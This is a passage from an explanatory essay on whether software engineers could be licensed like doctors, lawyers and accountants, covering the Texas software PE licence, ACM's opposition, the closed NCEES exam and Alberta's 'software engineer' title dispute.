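# Whether software engineering can be regulated like medicine, law and accounting

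## How doctors, lawyers and chartered accountants are regulated

In most countries, anyone may design, build and maintain software for pay. Other laws may apply to products such as a hospital's infusion pump or a bank's payment system, but the people who write the code usually need no particular degree, exam or registration. Doctors, lawyers and chartered accountants must meet entry requirements to join their professions. They then owe a duty that overrides the wishes of whoever pays them, and they have some legal protection if they are pressured to act against their own judgement. A professional body can discipline them and, in serious cases, end their careers.

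Engineers and lawyers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether software engineering could be regulated the same way, most recently over artificial intelligence. Chinmayi Sharma, a legal scholar, proposed in a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review* that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. Early in the article, she cites the AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19. Hundreds appeared within months, and some were built, tested and put to use within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools and judged none ready for real patients, but hospitals were already using some by then.

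Sharma blames engineers, saying that some lack the skill to make safer products and others have orders from their employers not to. Different parts of professional regulation address these two problems. An entry examination might screen out engineers who lack the skill, but it doesn't help a competent engineer whose manager wants the product shipped by a deadline. That engineer would have to rely on the duty to the public and the protection of independent judgement.

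Sharma takes medicine, accounting, law and the older branches of engineering as models. The first three are usually listed together but are less alike than that suggests, so it matters a good deal which of them software is supposed to copy.

### Licences, titles and reserved activities

A *licence* here means permission from the state that a person must have to do certain work lawfully. In California, for example, section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), makes it an offence to diagnose or treat another person's illness without a licence. A court can impose a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

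*Certification* is a voluntary credential, and people without it may still do the work. American doctors who meet a specialty board's requirements may call themselves "board certified". According to the Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine*, state law controls who may use that phrase in advertisements, but a licensed doctor without a board certificate may still practise and advertise the specialty.

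A *protected title* is a job title that only registered people may use, whether or not others may do the work. One example is "barrister", the English name for a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* describes a criminal offence of wilfully pretending to be a barrister, or using any name or description intended to falsely imply this.

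A *reserved activity* is a task that only licensed people may perform. Examples in England include starting and running a court case on someone else's behalf, and auditing a company's accounts.

*Self-regulation* means members of an occupation set its rules and discipline its members, under powers granted by law. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) regulates its members this way under a royal charter. ICAEW's *What is a Chartered Accountant?* describes chartered accountants as bound by its code of ethics and subject to its disciplinary procedures.

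Everyday labels are a poor guide to which of these applies. The California statute calls the medical licence a "certificate". A certified public accountant (CPA), the American counterpart of a chartered accountant, holds a licence despite the word "certified". A British doctor can be on the medical register without holding a licence to practise, which some retired doctors choose to show that they remain in good standing. When somebody proposes to "certify" or "register" programmers, it is worth checking what uncertified or unregistered programmers would be forbidden to do, because often the proposal would not restrict them at all.

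### From degree to renewal

An American who wants to be a doctor takes a bachelor's degree and then, usually, four years of medical school. Students take the national examination, the United States Medical Licensing Examination, in three steps spread across medical school and the first years of hospital work (osteopathic graduates have their own version). They then practise under supervision in a residency, which lasts three years or more depending on the specialty. State medical boards issue licences, each valid only in that state, and the amount of residency a doctor must complete first varies. In California, doctors renew their licence every two years, and the Medical Board requires at least 50 hours of approved continuing education in each cycle.

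A single national regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), oversees the whole British route. Students read medicine as a first degree and sit the Medical Licensing Assessment as part of it. When they graduate, the GMC grants them provisional registration, which allows them to enter foundation year 1, a supervised hospital year. Most people finish in twelve months, but a doctor may hold provisional registration for up to 1,125 days, according to the MDU, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes. The law firm Richard Nelson LLP explains that a doctor who completes the year can claim a certificate of experience and apply for full registration. Fully registered doctors then go through "revalidation", which the GMC describes in *The licence to practise* as regular appraisals with the employer, plus evidence sent to the GMC that the doctor is up to date and fit to practise.

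American lawyers must earn a bachelor's degree and a three-year law degree, and pass a state bar examination and, in most states, a separate ethics test. Examiners also look into the applicant's character. The state's highest court then admits the applicant to practise. Unlike medicine, law in most states requires no supervised practice, so a newly admitted lawyer may immediately take clients alone. To renew their licences, lawyers mostly need to pay annual fees and, in most states, complete hours of continuing education.

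England and Wales divide the legal profession into solicitors, the lawyers most clients deal with, and barristers. To qualify, a solicitor needs a degree or equivalent, a pass in the two-part Solicitors Qualifying Examination, and two years of qualifying work experience. The Solicitors Regulation Authority then admits the solicitor to the roll, and solicitors must renew a practising certificate each year to keep practising. The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, who take a vocational course and then a pupillage, an apprenticeship of about a year with experienced barristers. The Legal Services Board oversees both regulators but does not admit lawyers itself.

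In the United States, individual states license accountants too. Candidates need a degree, a pass in the four sections of the Uniform CPA Examination, and a period of professional experience. States usually required 150 hours of college credit, in effect a fifth year of study, and one year of experience. By June 2026, about 42 states had opened a route with less study and more work experience, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). *The Balance Sheet of Barriers Part 2* (2026), from the Knee Center, a research group at West Virginia University that studies licensing, found that many states also require an ethics examination or course, and that Utah tests candidates on its own accountancy rules. Almost every state requires about 80 hours of continuing education every two years for renewal.

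Of the three professions, British chartered accountancy has the training most like an apprenticeship. ICAEW requires at least three years of training, including practical experience, and trainees sit the institute's examinations while they work. Many have degrees, but ICAEW also accepts school leavers. Members commit to continuing training. To sign the audits that company law requires, a chartered accountant also needs an audit qualification and must work through a firm registered with a recognised supervisory body. ICAEW is one of several such bodies, and the Financial Reporting Council oversees them.

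Programmers already go through some of these stages. Many hold computing degrees, and most learn the job under senior colleagues who review their work. But no outside body examines them on the public's behalf or admits them to the profession, so none can expel them from it for doing the job badly.

### How much of the work is closed to outsiders

American doctors probably have the widest of these monopolies. California's section 2052 applies to any unlicensed person who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" any physical or mental condition, including a blemish. It also applies to people who only advertise themselves as practising, and anyone who helps them faces the same punishment. Such a broad ban would be unworkable without some delegation, so the Medical Board allows unlicensed medical assistants to do routine non-invasive tasks if a licensed supervisor is on the premises.

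The British rule is narrower than the Californian one. The GMC's *Licence to practise* lists the privileges that the *Medical Act 1983* reserves for licensed doctors. They include working in the National Health Service, the armed forces or a prison, writing prescriptions, signing death certificates, and recommending compulsory treatment for mental illness. Section 49 of the Act also penalises anyone who wilfully and falsely uses a title such as "physician" or "doctor of medicine". Someone who avoids the reserved activities and titles may still offer to treat the sick for money, as homeopaths do. But a person with a serious illness has little use for a healer who cannot prescribe or work in a public hospital, so the British rule may keep nearly as much business from unlicensed practitioners as the Californian one does.

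The two countries do differ in how they regulate lawyers. Every American state forbids unlicensed people to practise law. The definition of "practice" varies from state to state and is unclear at the margins, but it generally includes advising a particular person about that person's legal problem.

In England most of it is outside. The *Legal Services Act 2007* has six reserved activities:

- appearing before a court and examining witnesses
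- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents, chiefly those that transfer land or belong to court proceedings
- preparing the papers on which to found or oppose a grant of probate
- the work of notaries
- administering oaths

Doing any of these without authorisation or an exemption is a crime. People acting in their own case are exempt, and a court can give a particular helper permission to speak. All other legal work is open to anyone. The Legal Services Board states explicitly that giving legal advice is not a reserved activity.

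The boundary between reserved and unreserved legal work is odd in places. Schedule 2 of the Act leaves wills out of the reserved documents, so a person with no training may set up a business writing them, but the probate application made after the client dies is reserved. Powers of attorney and ordinary written agreements not intended to be deeds are also unreserved, while a contract for the sale of a house is reserved. Parliament did not design the list of six reserved activities from first principles in 2007, but carried it over from restrictions in earlier statutes. It also gave ministers the power to add activities by order.

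Accounting is the least restricted of the three professions in Britain. The statutory audit is the only part truly closed to outsiders, and ICAEW acknowledges that anyone may legally trade as an "accountant" with no qualifications, training or experience. British Business Bank's *Beware taking advice from an unqualified accountant* reports a survey in which only 18 per cent of respondents knew that the title was unprotected. "Chartered accountant" is a protected title, but its protection is weaker than that of "solicitor". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2020) points out that where a statute protects a title, the regulator can usually prosecute people who misuse it. ICAEW relies on a charter instead and polices the title itself. ICAEW's *Protecting the title 'chartered accountant'* describes complaints arriving every week, usually about former members who still use the description or people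 who never belonged.

American states restrict accountancy more. In New York, the state education department (NYSED) issues the licences, and under its *Article 149* only licensed people may practise public accountancy or use the title "certified public accountant". Public accountancy centres on auditing, and a company's own bookkeeper needs no licence in New York or anywhere else in the country.

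A proposal to treat programmers like professionals could mean several different laws. A law modelled on Californian medicine would make it an offence to write even a local bakery's website without a licence. One modelled on English law would restrict only a short list of software tasks. One modelled on British accounting would let anyone program but restrict the use of one title. Much of the disagreement about licensing programmers seems to come from people having different models in mind.

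### Software beside the three professions

| | Medicine | Law | Accounting | Software work today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Medical degree, licensing examination, supervised hospital work | US: law degree and bar examination. England: qualifying examination and two years' work experience (solicitors) | US: degree, CPA examination, one or two years' experience. UK: examinations and at least three years' training (chartered accountants) | Whatever the employer or client asks for |
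| **What the law reserves** | US states: diagnosis and treatment in general. UK: doctors' titles, prescribing and other listed acts | US states: the practice of law, including advice. England: six activities | US states: public accountancy and the CPA title. UK: statutory audit and the title "chartered accountant" | In most places nothing; some jurisdictions restrict the title "engineer" |
| **Who regulates** | State medical boards; the General Medical Council | State supreme courts and bar agencies; in England two main regulators under the Legal Services Board | State boards of accountancy; ICAEW and similar bodies, with the Financial Reporting Council over audit | No regulator of the occupation |
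| **Who is owed the first duty** | The patient | The court, then the client | The public, above all those who rely on audited accounts | The employer or client, by contract; voluntary codes put the public first |
| **Who may own the firm** | California: doctors, with narrow exceptions. UK: no general bar on outsiders | Most US states: lawyers only. England: outsiders too, if the firm has the right licence | Most US states: CPAs must hold a majority. UK audit firms: qualified auditors must control most of the votes | Anyone |

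In the row on first duties, the three professions do not all put the same party first. A doctor's first duty is to the patient. Lawyers are in a more awkward position, because section 1 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* requires those who appear in court to observe a duty to the court "to act with independence in the interests of justice", and also requires lawyers to keep their clients' affairs confidential. An auditor's first duty is to people the auditor may never meet. Software engineering is closest to auditing in this respect, because the people who suffer when a program fails are often not the ones who paid for it.

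Ownership rules vary more than anything else in the table. California bars businesses owned by people who are not doctors from offering diagnosis or treatment, on the theory that the owners will end up controlling medical decisions. England lets outside investors own law firms. Both places have working professions, so a profession can work without a ban on outside owners, though a ban may affect how independent its members are.

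### How medicine and accounting came to need a licence

None of these monopolies is ancient in its present form, and their history includes reversals. In early nineteenth-century New York, only members of county medical societies were licensed to practise medicine. Outsiders, apart from herbalists known as "botanic doctors", faced a penalty of $25 for each offence, and no unlicensed healer could sue a patient for an unpaid bill. *State Legislation Respecting Medical Practice*, an article in a medical journal of the time, complained that a law of May 1844 had abolished the penalty and let anybody practise and collect fees. In exchange, unlicensed healers became open to prosecution for malpractice and gross ignorance, so for a time the state relied on punishing bad results instead of controlling who could practise.

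By 1890 New York was again controlling entry to medicine, but loosely, since a medical college's diploma served as a licence. Under a law passed that year, a diploma was no longer enough from September 1891, and candidates had to pass a state examination. *The Board of Medical Examiners of the State of New York*, an editorial from July 1890, welcomed the law as the most important medical law of the century. The law responded to complaints that colleges had been giving diplomas to people who knew too little.

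Britain's Medical Act of 1858 set up a register but did not ban unqualified practice. Section 40, reproduced in Irish Statute Book's *Medical Act, 1858*, set a penalty of up to twenty pounds for falsely claiming to be on the register. Brown (1981), in *Defining the Medical Profession in Mid-Nineteenth Century Bristol*, recounts that reformers had wanted automatic prosecution of the unqualified and were disappointed. The 1983 Act kept the same approach and much of the same wording about titles.

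A West Virginia case settled whether an American state could go further. An 1882 law there allowed three groups to practise medicine: graduates of a "reputable" medical college, people who had practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, and people who passed an examination by the board of health. The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr* describes a book by the historian James Mohr, who calls this the country's first effective medical licence law. Frank Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876, too short a time for the ten-year rule. He held a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the board did not consider that college reputable. A court fined him fifty dollars, and he appealed, arguing that his livelihood was property and that the state had destroyed it without due process of law.

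Dent lost his case in the U.S. Supreme Court in January 1889 (*Dent v. West Virginia*). Justice Field agreed that the right to continue in a profession can be of great value and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily. But the test he set for qualifications was lenient. A state may require them, however strict, so long as they suit the occupation and people can attain them "by reasonable study or application". Field added that the state could impose further conditions on doctors already in practice as medical knowledge advanced, which is roughly the principle behind continuing education today.

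Accounting took a different path in Britain, where the state created much of the work before it restricted who could do it. ICAEW's *Tracing an accountancy ancestor* (2008) ties the profession's growth to the Companies Acts and Bankruptcy Acts of the nineteenth century. An official history in *Audit market investigation* traces the law on statutory audit to Victorian company legislation beginning in 1844. The Society of Accountants in Edinburgh obtained a royal charter in 1854, which its successor, the Scottish institute ICAS, still publishes. Members of five English bodies obtained theirs in 1880. The 1880 charter gave them a name and standing, but *Constructing the well qualified chartered accountant in England and Wales* (Anderson et al., 2005) notes that it gave them no exclusive claim to the word "accountant". Parliament did not confine company audits to members of recognised bodies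 until the 1940s.

The United States also began by regulating only a title. New York's law of 17 April 1896, reprinted in an accountancy journal as *Certified Public Accountants*, created the CPA. Others could still do accounts for the public under other names. When New York later restricted the practice as well as the title, it made an exception for existing accountants. According to NYSED's *License Information*, those with six years' experience who filed a declaration before October 1959 could become licensed "public accountants" without meeting any education or examination requirement.

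West Virginia's ten-year rule had done the same for established doctors, but Dent had missed qualifying by about five years. Any software licence would raise this problem on a much larger scale, because the people who would need one are already doing the job. If a legislature exempts them all, holding a licence will be little evidence of competence for a generation, but if it exempts none, it will face Dent's complaint from everyone in the industry.

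### Why buyers' ignorance is the usual justification

Justice Field also gave the reason that defenders of licensing have used ever since. Everyone may need a doctor, he wrote, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that the doctor has, so patients have to rely on a licence issued by people who can judge. Economists call this problem asymmetric information, meaning that the seller knows the quality of the work and the buyer does not. It can lower the quality of work in an unregulated market, because buyers who cannot tell good work from bad will not pay extra for good work. Careful practitioners then earn nothing more for their care, and some leave or stop being careful.

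The rival explanation is that practitioners want licensing because it keeps competitors out and fees high. In a story from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments, the governor of a midwestern state asks a trade's representatives which of the two explanations applies to them, and their spokesman replies, "A little of each."

In *Specialization and Regulation*, the economists Law and Kim (2004) examined whether American states adopted licensing to protect uninformed buyers or because practitioners lobbied for it. For eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930, they estimated the odds that a state would have a licensing law by a given census year. Their main predictors were the share of people living in cities, as a measure of anonymity, and the number of practitioners per head of population, as a measure of lobbying strength. They used city living because people in small towns are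 more likely to know which practitioners are incompetent. More urban states licensed architects, lawyers, doctors and vets sooner, which fits the consumer-protection explanation. But in eight of the eleven occupations, states with more practitioners per head also adopted licensing sooner, which fits the lobbying explanation at least as well. Law and Kim concede that practitioners might press for a law under either theory. Better evidence for the consumer-protection explanation, which they favour, is that states with stricter medical licensing had lower death rates in infancy, in childbirth and from appendicitis, where a competent doctor could make a difference at the time, though not lower death rates overall.

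Allowing for other factors, states licensed doctors, dentists and lawyers earlier than barbers, and engineers later than barbers. Law and Kim's explanation is that a patient has little to go on when choosing a doctor, whereas an engineer usually works for a firm that can judge the engineer's ability. They quote an old issue of the *American Machinist* on the engineer's employer, who "is usually more or less of an engineer himself".

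Most programmers also work for firms, and a software company is at least as able to judge a programmer as an examination board would be. If the only reason for a licence were that employers cannot judge competence, the case for licensing programmers would be weak. Sharma's argument starts instead with the people who use or depend on the finished system and cannot look inside it. They did not choose the engineer and would have no occasion to check a licence. Of the three professions, only accounting has faced quite this situation on a large scale. A company pays its auditor, but strangers rely on the audit, and the law allows only licensed auditors to do this work while leaving most other accounting work open to anyone.

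## What happened where software engineers were licensed

When Texas and several Canadian provinces began to license software engineers, they used the existing engineering licence, which predates computers. Its holders are called *Professional Engineers*, abbreviated PE in the United States and P.Eng. in Canada. Texas opened the licence to software engineers in 1998. A national software examination followed in 2013 but ended in 2019 because so few people took it. In Canada the dispute was mostly over the word "engineer", and Alberta's legislature settled it in that province by letting anyone use the title "software engineer".

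### How an engineer becomes a PE

Wyoming passed the first American law on engineering licences in 1907, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), and every state now has one. NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, writes the examinations that the state boards use. Other details vary by state. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, describe a model law that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) promotes. Under it, a candidate must:

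1. earn a four-year degree from an engineering programme that the accreditation board ABET has approved
2. pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) examination, usually in the last year of the degree
3. complete four years of acceptable experience
4. pass a second examination, on the principles and practice of a branch such as civil or electrical engineering
5. supply written recommendations from engineers who already hold the licence

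A professional engineer (PE) is allowed to offer engineering services to the public and to sign plans that a state agency has to approve, such as those for a road. The engineer also stamps the plans with a personal seal. This is *sign-off*, formal approval by a named, licensed person who is responsible for the whole work. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the design, but only the person who authorises it needs a licence.

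Most states issue a general "Professional Engineer" licence that doesn't name a branch of engineering. An engineer who passed the civil examination must therefore decide whether they are competent to take on, say, a control system. If engineers go beyond their competence, the state licensing board can fine them or take away their licences.

Most American engineers never need a licence, because of the *industrial exemption*. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) describes the rule in Texas, where Speed had been executive director of the licensing board. The exemption covers engineers who practise only for a full-time employer, and only on the employer's own facilities or the products it manufactures. They may not offer their services to anyone else or use an engineering title outside the company, so Speed advises them to practise "title abstinence" when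 they leave work. Nearly every state has a similar rule for company employees, and federal employees are usually exempt too.

The exemption makes the licence common in some branches and rare in others. In 2001, the share of engineers who held the licence was highest in civil engineering, at about 40 per cent, and lowest in electrical engineering, at 10 per cent. Civil engineers often sell designs to the public or submit them to the state, while electrical engineers more often work for manufacturers.

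Those percentages can't easily be updated, because NCEES does not divide its count of licensed engineers (537,991 in their home states in 2025) by branch. Massachusetts publishes numbers by branch, though not as shares of all the engineers working there. Between January 2003 and October 2024, its licensed civil engineers rose from 5,497 to 7,836 and its electrical engineers fell from 2,231 to 2,074, according to *Total Licensed MA Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (2024). If other states are similar, licences have become even more concentrated among civil engineers.

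### Texas opens the licence to software

For almost forty years, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers had licensed some people who worked on software, but under disciplines such as electrical or industrial engineering. In June 1998 it made software engineering a separate discipline. Texas was the first state to do this, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999).

The board gave different people different reasons for licensing software engineers. Speed writes that "software engineer" had become such a common job title that the legal limits on the word "engineer" threatened to burden the industry, so the board wanted to make a licence easier to get. But when a panel from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and practitioners, asked the board's representatives for their reason, they replied, "To assure the public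 safety." A licence can easily achieve the first aim without the second, because it lets programmers use the title even if their programs are no safer than before.

Texas law defined engineering as work that nobody can do adequately without an engineering education, which Speed admits is circular. Speed reads the definition as covering software for real-time systems, power systems, and mechanical and electrical devices. Someone who wrote business or financial software was usually not practising engineering and needed no licence, but broke the law by calling the work "software engineering". The board seems to have widened its view later. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) quotes a 2011 board description that includes information and financial systems, user interfaces and networks.

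Since no software examination existed, the Texas board licensed people based on their record. Applicants needed at least 12 years of engineering experience if they had an accredited engineering degree, or 16 if they had another suitable degree. Nine people, including five licensed engineers, had to vouch for each applicant. NSPE's model law requires only four years of experience from an engineer who passes both examinations, so Texas required three or four times as much from software engineers. Speed expected a future examination to reduce the requirement by eight years.

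Some legislators thought the board was moving too soon. *S.B. No. 1353*, which Senator Barrientos filed in the Texas Legislature in March 1999, would originally have stopped the board from regulating software engineering until it had a suitable examination and at least four institutions had offered accredited degrees for three years. Everyone already doing the work on the day regulation began could have carried on without a licence, much as established doctors and accountants had under earlier licensing laws. The version that a legislative committee approved in May, by six votes to one, would instead have required the board to appoint an advisory committee to review whether there was a good reason to license software engineers at all. The board could have issued no separate software licences until it had acted on that advice. The board kept its experience-only route open until 2006, so neither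 version held it up for long, if at all.

### ACM refuses to help

The board also wanted an examination, and asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, a similar body within the electrical engineers' institute, to help decide what the examination should test. The two societies had worked together since 1993 on making software engineering a profession. Their projects included a code of ethics and a *body of knowledge*, the agreed, written account of what a competent practitioner must know.

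ACM appointed its advisory panel in March 1999. In May, after reading the panel's report, ACM's council passed a motion opposing the licensing of software engineers "at this time". In the motion, reprinted in ACM (2002), the council called licensing premature and said it would not be effective against problems of software quality and reliability. ACM then stopped working on the Texas examination and asked the board to remove ACM's name from its website.

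*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in ACM's magazine, gives the council's reasons. To protect the public, the board needed a test that would show who could write programs that never endanger anyone, and the panel agreed that nobody knew how to devise one. Programmers had no equivalent of the building code that structural engineers can check a building against. The column also points out that the Texas scheme applied to consultants but not to employees of companies that produce safety-critical systems. Several council members also suspected that organizations funded by engineers' fees saw programmers as a growth market.

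The panel was split. Some members thought that states would license software engineers whatever ACM did, so ACM should help them do it well. Some also hoped that setting up a licence would make the field mature. The majority replied that ACM's involvement would mislead people into thinking that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software. This is a strong objection to a licence meant to guarantee safety, but a weaker one to a licence meant only to certify minimum competence, as most professional licences are.

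ACM kept working with the IEEE Computer Society on the body of knowledge for another year. It left their joint committee in June 2000, when its council decided that the committee had become too closely tied to PE licensing. An ACM task force on safety-critical software, led by Knight and Leveson, also concluded unanimously that the PE licence would be neither practical nor effective for the people who write such software. The IEEE Computer Society supported licensing and later helped sponsor a national examination.

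Two professors at Rice University in Houston looked back on the Texas licence after four years, in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They concluded that the licence had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had ever asked them about it, and graduates who had joined Texas software companies told them it was almost invisible there. The only change they could report at Rice was the renaming of their "software engineering" course to "software construction".

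The phrase "practically no effect" needs some care, because the article is an opinion piece by two people who say they had been sceptical from the start. They did not count licences or compare software failures before and after 1998. Their accounts from students and graduates are decent evidence that the industry ignored the licence. But a licence that hardly anyone noticed could not have done much good or harm, so this evidence undercuts the critics as well as the supporters. The professors had feared that licensing would shut leading researchers out of consulting and force universities to teach a rigid curriculum, and neither had happened by 2002.

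### The national examination

According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, and candidates then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. Laplante and colleagues write that Texas stopped licensing software engineers altogether in 2009 to wait for a national exam.

By then four organisations were pressing for an examination: NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA, which represents IEEE's American members. They had to persuade NCEES that software engineering was a distinct branch of engineering with enough accredited degrees, that at least ten states would offer the examination, and that they could find experts to write it. Thornton recounts that NCEES approved the examination in August 2009, after ten state boards had asked for it.

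To decide what to test, a committee of software professionals listed the tasks and knowledge that the job might call for. The organisers then asked other software professionals to rate how much each item mattered to a new licensee's ability to protect the public. Of 4,386 people with working email addresses, 323 completed the survey, including 64 who were already licensed engineers. They rated 152 of the 186 items highly enough to count as validated. The resulting plan was for an examination of 80 questions, and the largest group, with 14 questions, covered working out what a system is required to do. Respondents wanted about 10 per cent of the examination to cover safety, security and privacy, but the committee raised this to 14 per cent.

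The designers, Laplante and colleagues, expected every state eventually to require a licence for people who build software that could affect public health, safety or welfare. In 2012 they named nine states that would join Texas in doing so: Alabama, Delaware, Florida, Michigan, Missouri, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina and Virginia. But they noted that many states exempted engineers who work for companies or the government, and those engineers write most of the software in question.

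The software engineering examination was first held in 2013, and its first five sittings had 81 candidates. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering examination. NCEES must review any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its committee reviewed the software engineering examination in January 2018 and recommended closing it. The board of directors agreed in February, and NCEES announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last.

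Low numbers trigger a review but do not automatically end an examination. The nuclear engineering examination was still offered in 2024–25, when only 13 people took it for the first time. The committee also considered whether the number of software candidates was likely to grow, and had reason to doubt it. Tim Miller, the NCEES director of exam services, told NSPE that much of the discussion had been about how many people with software engineering degrees were taking even the FE examination. People who skipped the FE were unlikely to take the second examination.

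### Why so few people wanted it

One possible cause is the FE examination. When Knight and Leveson described it, the morning session covered subjects that most computer science students never study, such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. It now has seven versions, including one for electrical and computer engineering, but none for software. Collins, an associate dean of engineering and a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, calls it an obstacle for many competent software engineers. Collins recommended that those who could pass it take the PE examination in computer engineering, which covers software design, operating systems and computer security.

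Few took that advice. The table gives the number of people who sat each examination for the first time in 2024–25, according to NCEES.

| Branch | FE examination | PE examination |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 16,639 | 13,216 |
| Mechanical | 11,552 | 3,440 |
| Electrical and computer | 5,882 | 2,825 |
| – power | | 2,632 |
| – electronics, controls and communications | | 172 |
| – computer engineering | | 21 |

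In electrical and computer engineering, 64 per cent of first-time candidates passed the FE examination, slightly more than in civil engineering. Thousands of people with training close to computing therefore pass it every year, but almost none go on to take the computer engineering examination. The two columns cover different people, since candidates usually sit the examinations years apart, but that could hardly account for a figure as low as 21. The FE examination may well keep computer science graduates away, but it does not explain why people who have passed it lose interest in the licence unless they work in power, where plans for buildings and other facilities often need a PE's signature.

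In Britain in the 1990s, software engineers could obtain a professional title, Chartered Engineer, without an American-style fundamentals examination. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant, wrote in a sidebar to Speed's article that the title had been open to them for almost a decade. They needed sponsors and a technical interview, but long experience could substitute for formal training and sometimes even for a degree. Burridge's impression was that only a small minority applied. Employers did not ask for the title in job advertisements because so few people had it, which left engineers with little reason to apply. This is one consultant's view, without figures, but it suggests that making the licence easier to get would not have been enough to persuade most engineers to get it.

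American employers had little reason to ask for licensed engineers either. David Vickers, another member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, argues in IEEE-USA InSight that the industrial exemption removes most of the demand for them in electronics, computing and software. Nobody expects even a careful manufacturer to use them. Vickers adds that some public bodies want to require licensed engineers for certain work but struggle to because there are so few. He wants governments to favour bids that put a licensed engineer in charge, which might create some demand without changing the exemption.

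The lack of legal need seems the most important of these explanations, since it also accounts for much of the employers' indifference. A firm that designs bridges must have a PE because the state will not accept its drawings otherwise, whereas a firm that makes infusion pumps can have its own employees write the software without a licence. Miller similarly said that it is "tough to get people to take the exam" if state boards do not regulate the profession.

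Supporters of licensing can fairly say that nobody in the United States has tried a compulsory licence for most software engineers. Texas and NCEES tried something close to a voluntary credential, and the low numbers show little demand for one. Those numbers are weaker evidence of what a licence would do if the people who write safety-critical software had to have it. To find out, a state would have to narrow the industrial exemption, and unless it did so only for software, the change would also affect the many mechanical and electrical engineers who now work without a licence.

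### Canada and the word "engineer"

Canadian engineers regulate themselves through an association in each province, which issues licences. In the late 1990s the associations' national council declared software engineering a branch of engineering like any other, to be taught in engineering faculties and practised only by licensed engineers (P.Eng. holders).

Universities had been teaching software engineering in computer science departments for years. When Memorial University of Newfoundland started a programme called "software engineering" outside its engineering faculty, the national council and the provincial association sued. When ACM's column *Not Now, Not Like This* appeared, the two sides had suspended the lawsuit and agreed to let a mediation panel decide. The national council also filed trademarks on the words "engineer" and "engineering". Computer science departments, the main society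 of Canadian software professionals and the technology companies' trade association all opposed the council, and several attempts at compromise had failed by the early 2000s.

Some provincial associations meanwhile made it easier for programmers to join. In a second sidebar to Speed's article, Keri Schreiner reported that Ontario's association would license people without an accredited engineering degree if they passed written examinations or had more than the usual four years' experience. They also had to know the fundamentals of software design and programming, know three of seven specialised areas, and pass an examination on law and ethics. British Columbia's association said in June 1999 that it would begin licensing software engineers, and it accepted degrees in computing and physics as well as engineering. Like Texas, both would license people without the accredited engineering degree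 that NSPE's model law requires.

Most people in the industry still had no licence, and many called themselves software engineers anyway. Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), had nearly 70,000 registrants (APEGA, 2023). It asked a court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton software company, and Getty Images, which operates in Alberta as iStock, from using the title for unlicensed staff. Only three people at the two companies held APEGA permits. APEGA relied on a section of the provincial engineering act that bars anyone without a licence or permit from combining the word "engineer" with another name or title.

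Justice Little refused the injunction on 9 November 2023. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, the court found that the companies' software engineers were not practising engineering. They designed, built, tested and maintained software, used a title that was normal in their industry, and had not sought APEGA's accreditation. APEGA (2023) feared that the ruling would open the title "engineer" in every branch of engineering to anyone who avoided the letters "P.Eng." and did not practise engineering.

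The provincial government was already changing the law. An amendment that came into force on 7 December 2023 allows unlicensed people to call themselves software engineers and lets the minister add related titles by regulation. The minister, Rajan Sawhney, said this would help the technology sector grow without lowering APEGA's standards. In *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, APEGA's chief executive, Nagendran, blamed lobbying by technology companies, which believed they needed the title to recruit the best people. As a compromise, APEGA had proposed that unlicensed people put "non-registered" after the title, but the government rejected this.

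APEGA appealed the day after the amendment took effect. It accepted that the title "software engineer" was now open to everyone, but wanted the court to rule on other titles, such as "data engineer", and on the test for granting an injunction. Mondaq's *Eye On Regulation* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot, because the parties had argued only about "software engineer" and the judges did not want to interfere with the minister's power to exempt more titles. APEGA took some comfort from the ruling, because the court said some of Justice Little's remarks were not essential to the decision and set no precedent. APEGA reads the law as exempting only "software engineer", and has said it will take no further legal action.

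The amendment let people without a licence use a protected title, but it did not change the rules on practising engineering. According to Nagendran, anyone who practises engineering in Alberta's technology industry must still have a licence, and a company that offers engineering services must still have a permit. But the province has not settled which software work counts as engineering. Justice Little found that the staff of two software companies were not practising engineering, and the Court of Appeal did not address the question.

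## Whether a licence can define software engineering and test for it

Before a state can license an occupation, it has to decide which work needs a licence, what licence holders must know and how to test that knowledge. Medicine has workable answers to all three questions. Knight and Leveson, who led ACM's task force on safety-critical software, argued in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that software engineering lacked them.

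Some objections to licensing software engineers would apply to any licence. Others apply only to the Professional Engineer (PE) licence that American states issue, and a different kind of licence could avoid them. ACM raised both kinds in its 2002 statement. It thought the field too immature for any licence to give assurance that systems are reliable, and it objected to the engineering subjects that PE candidates had to study.

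### Which work would need a licence

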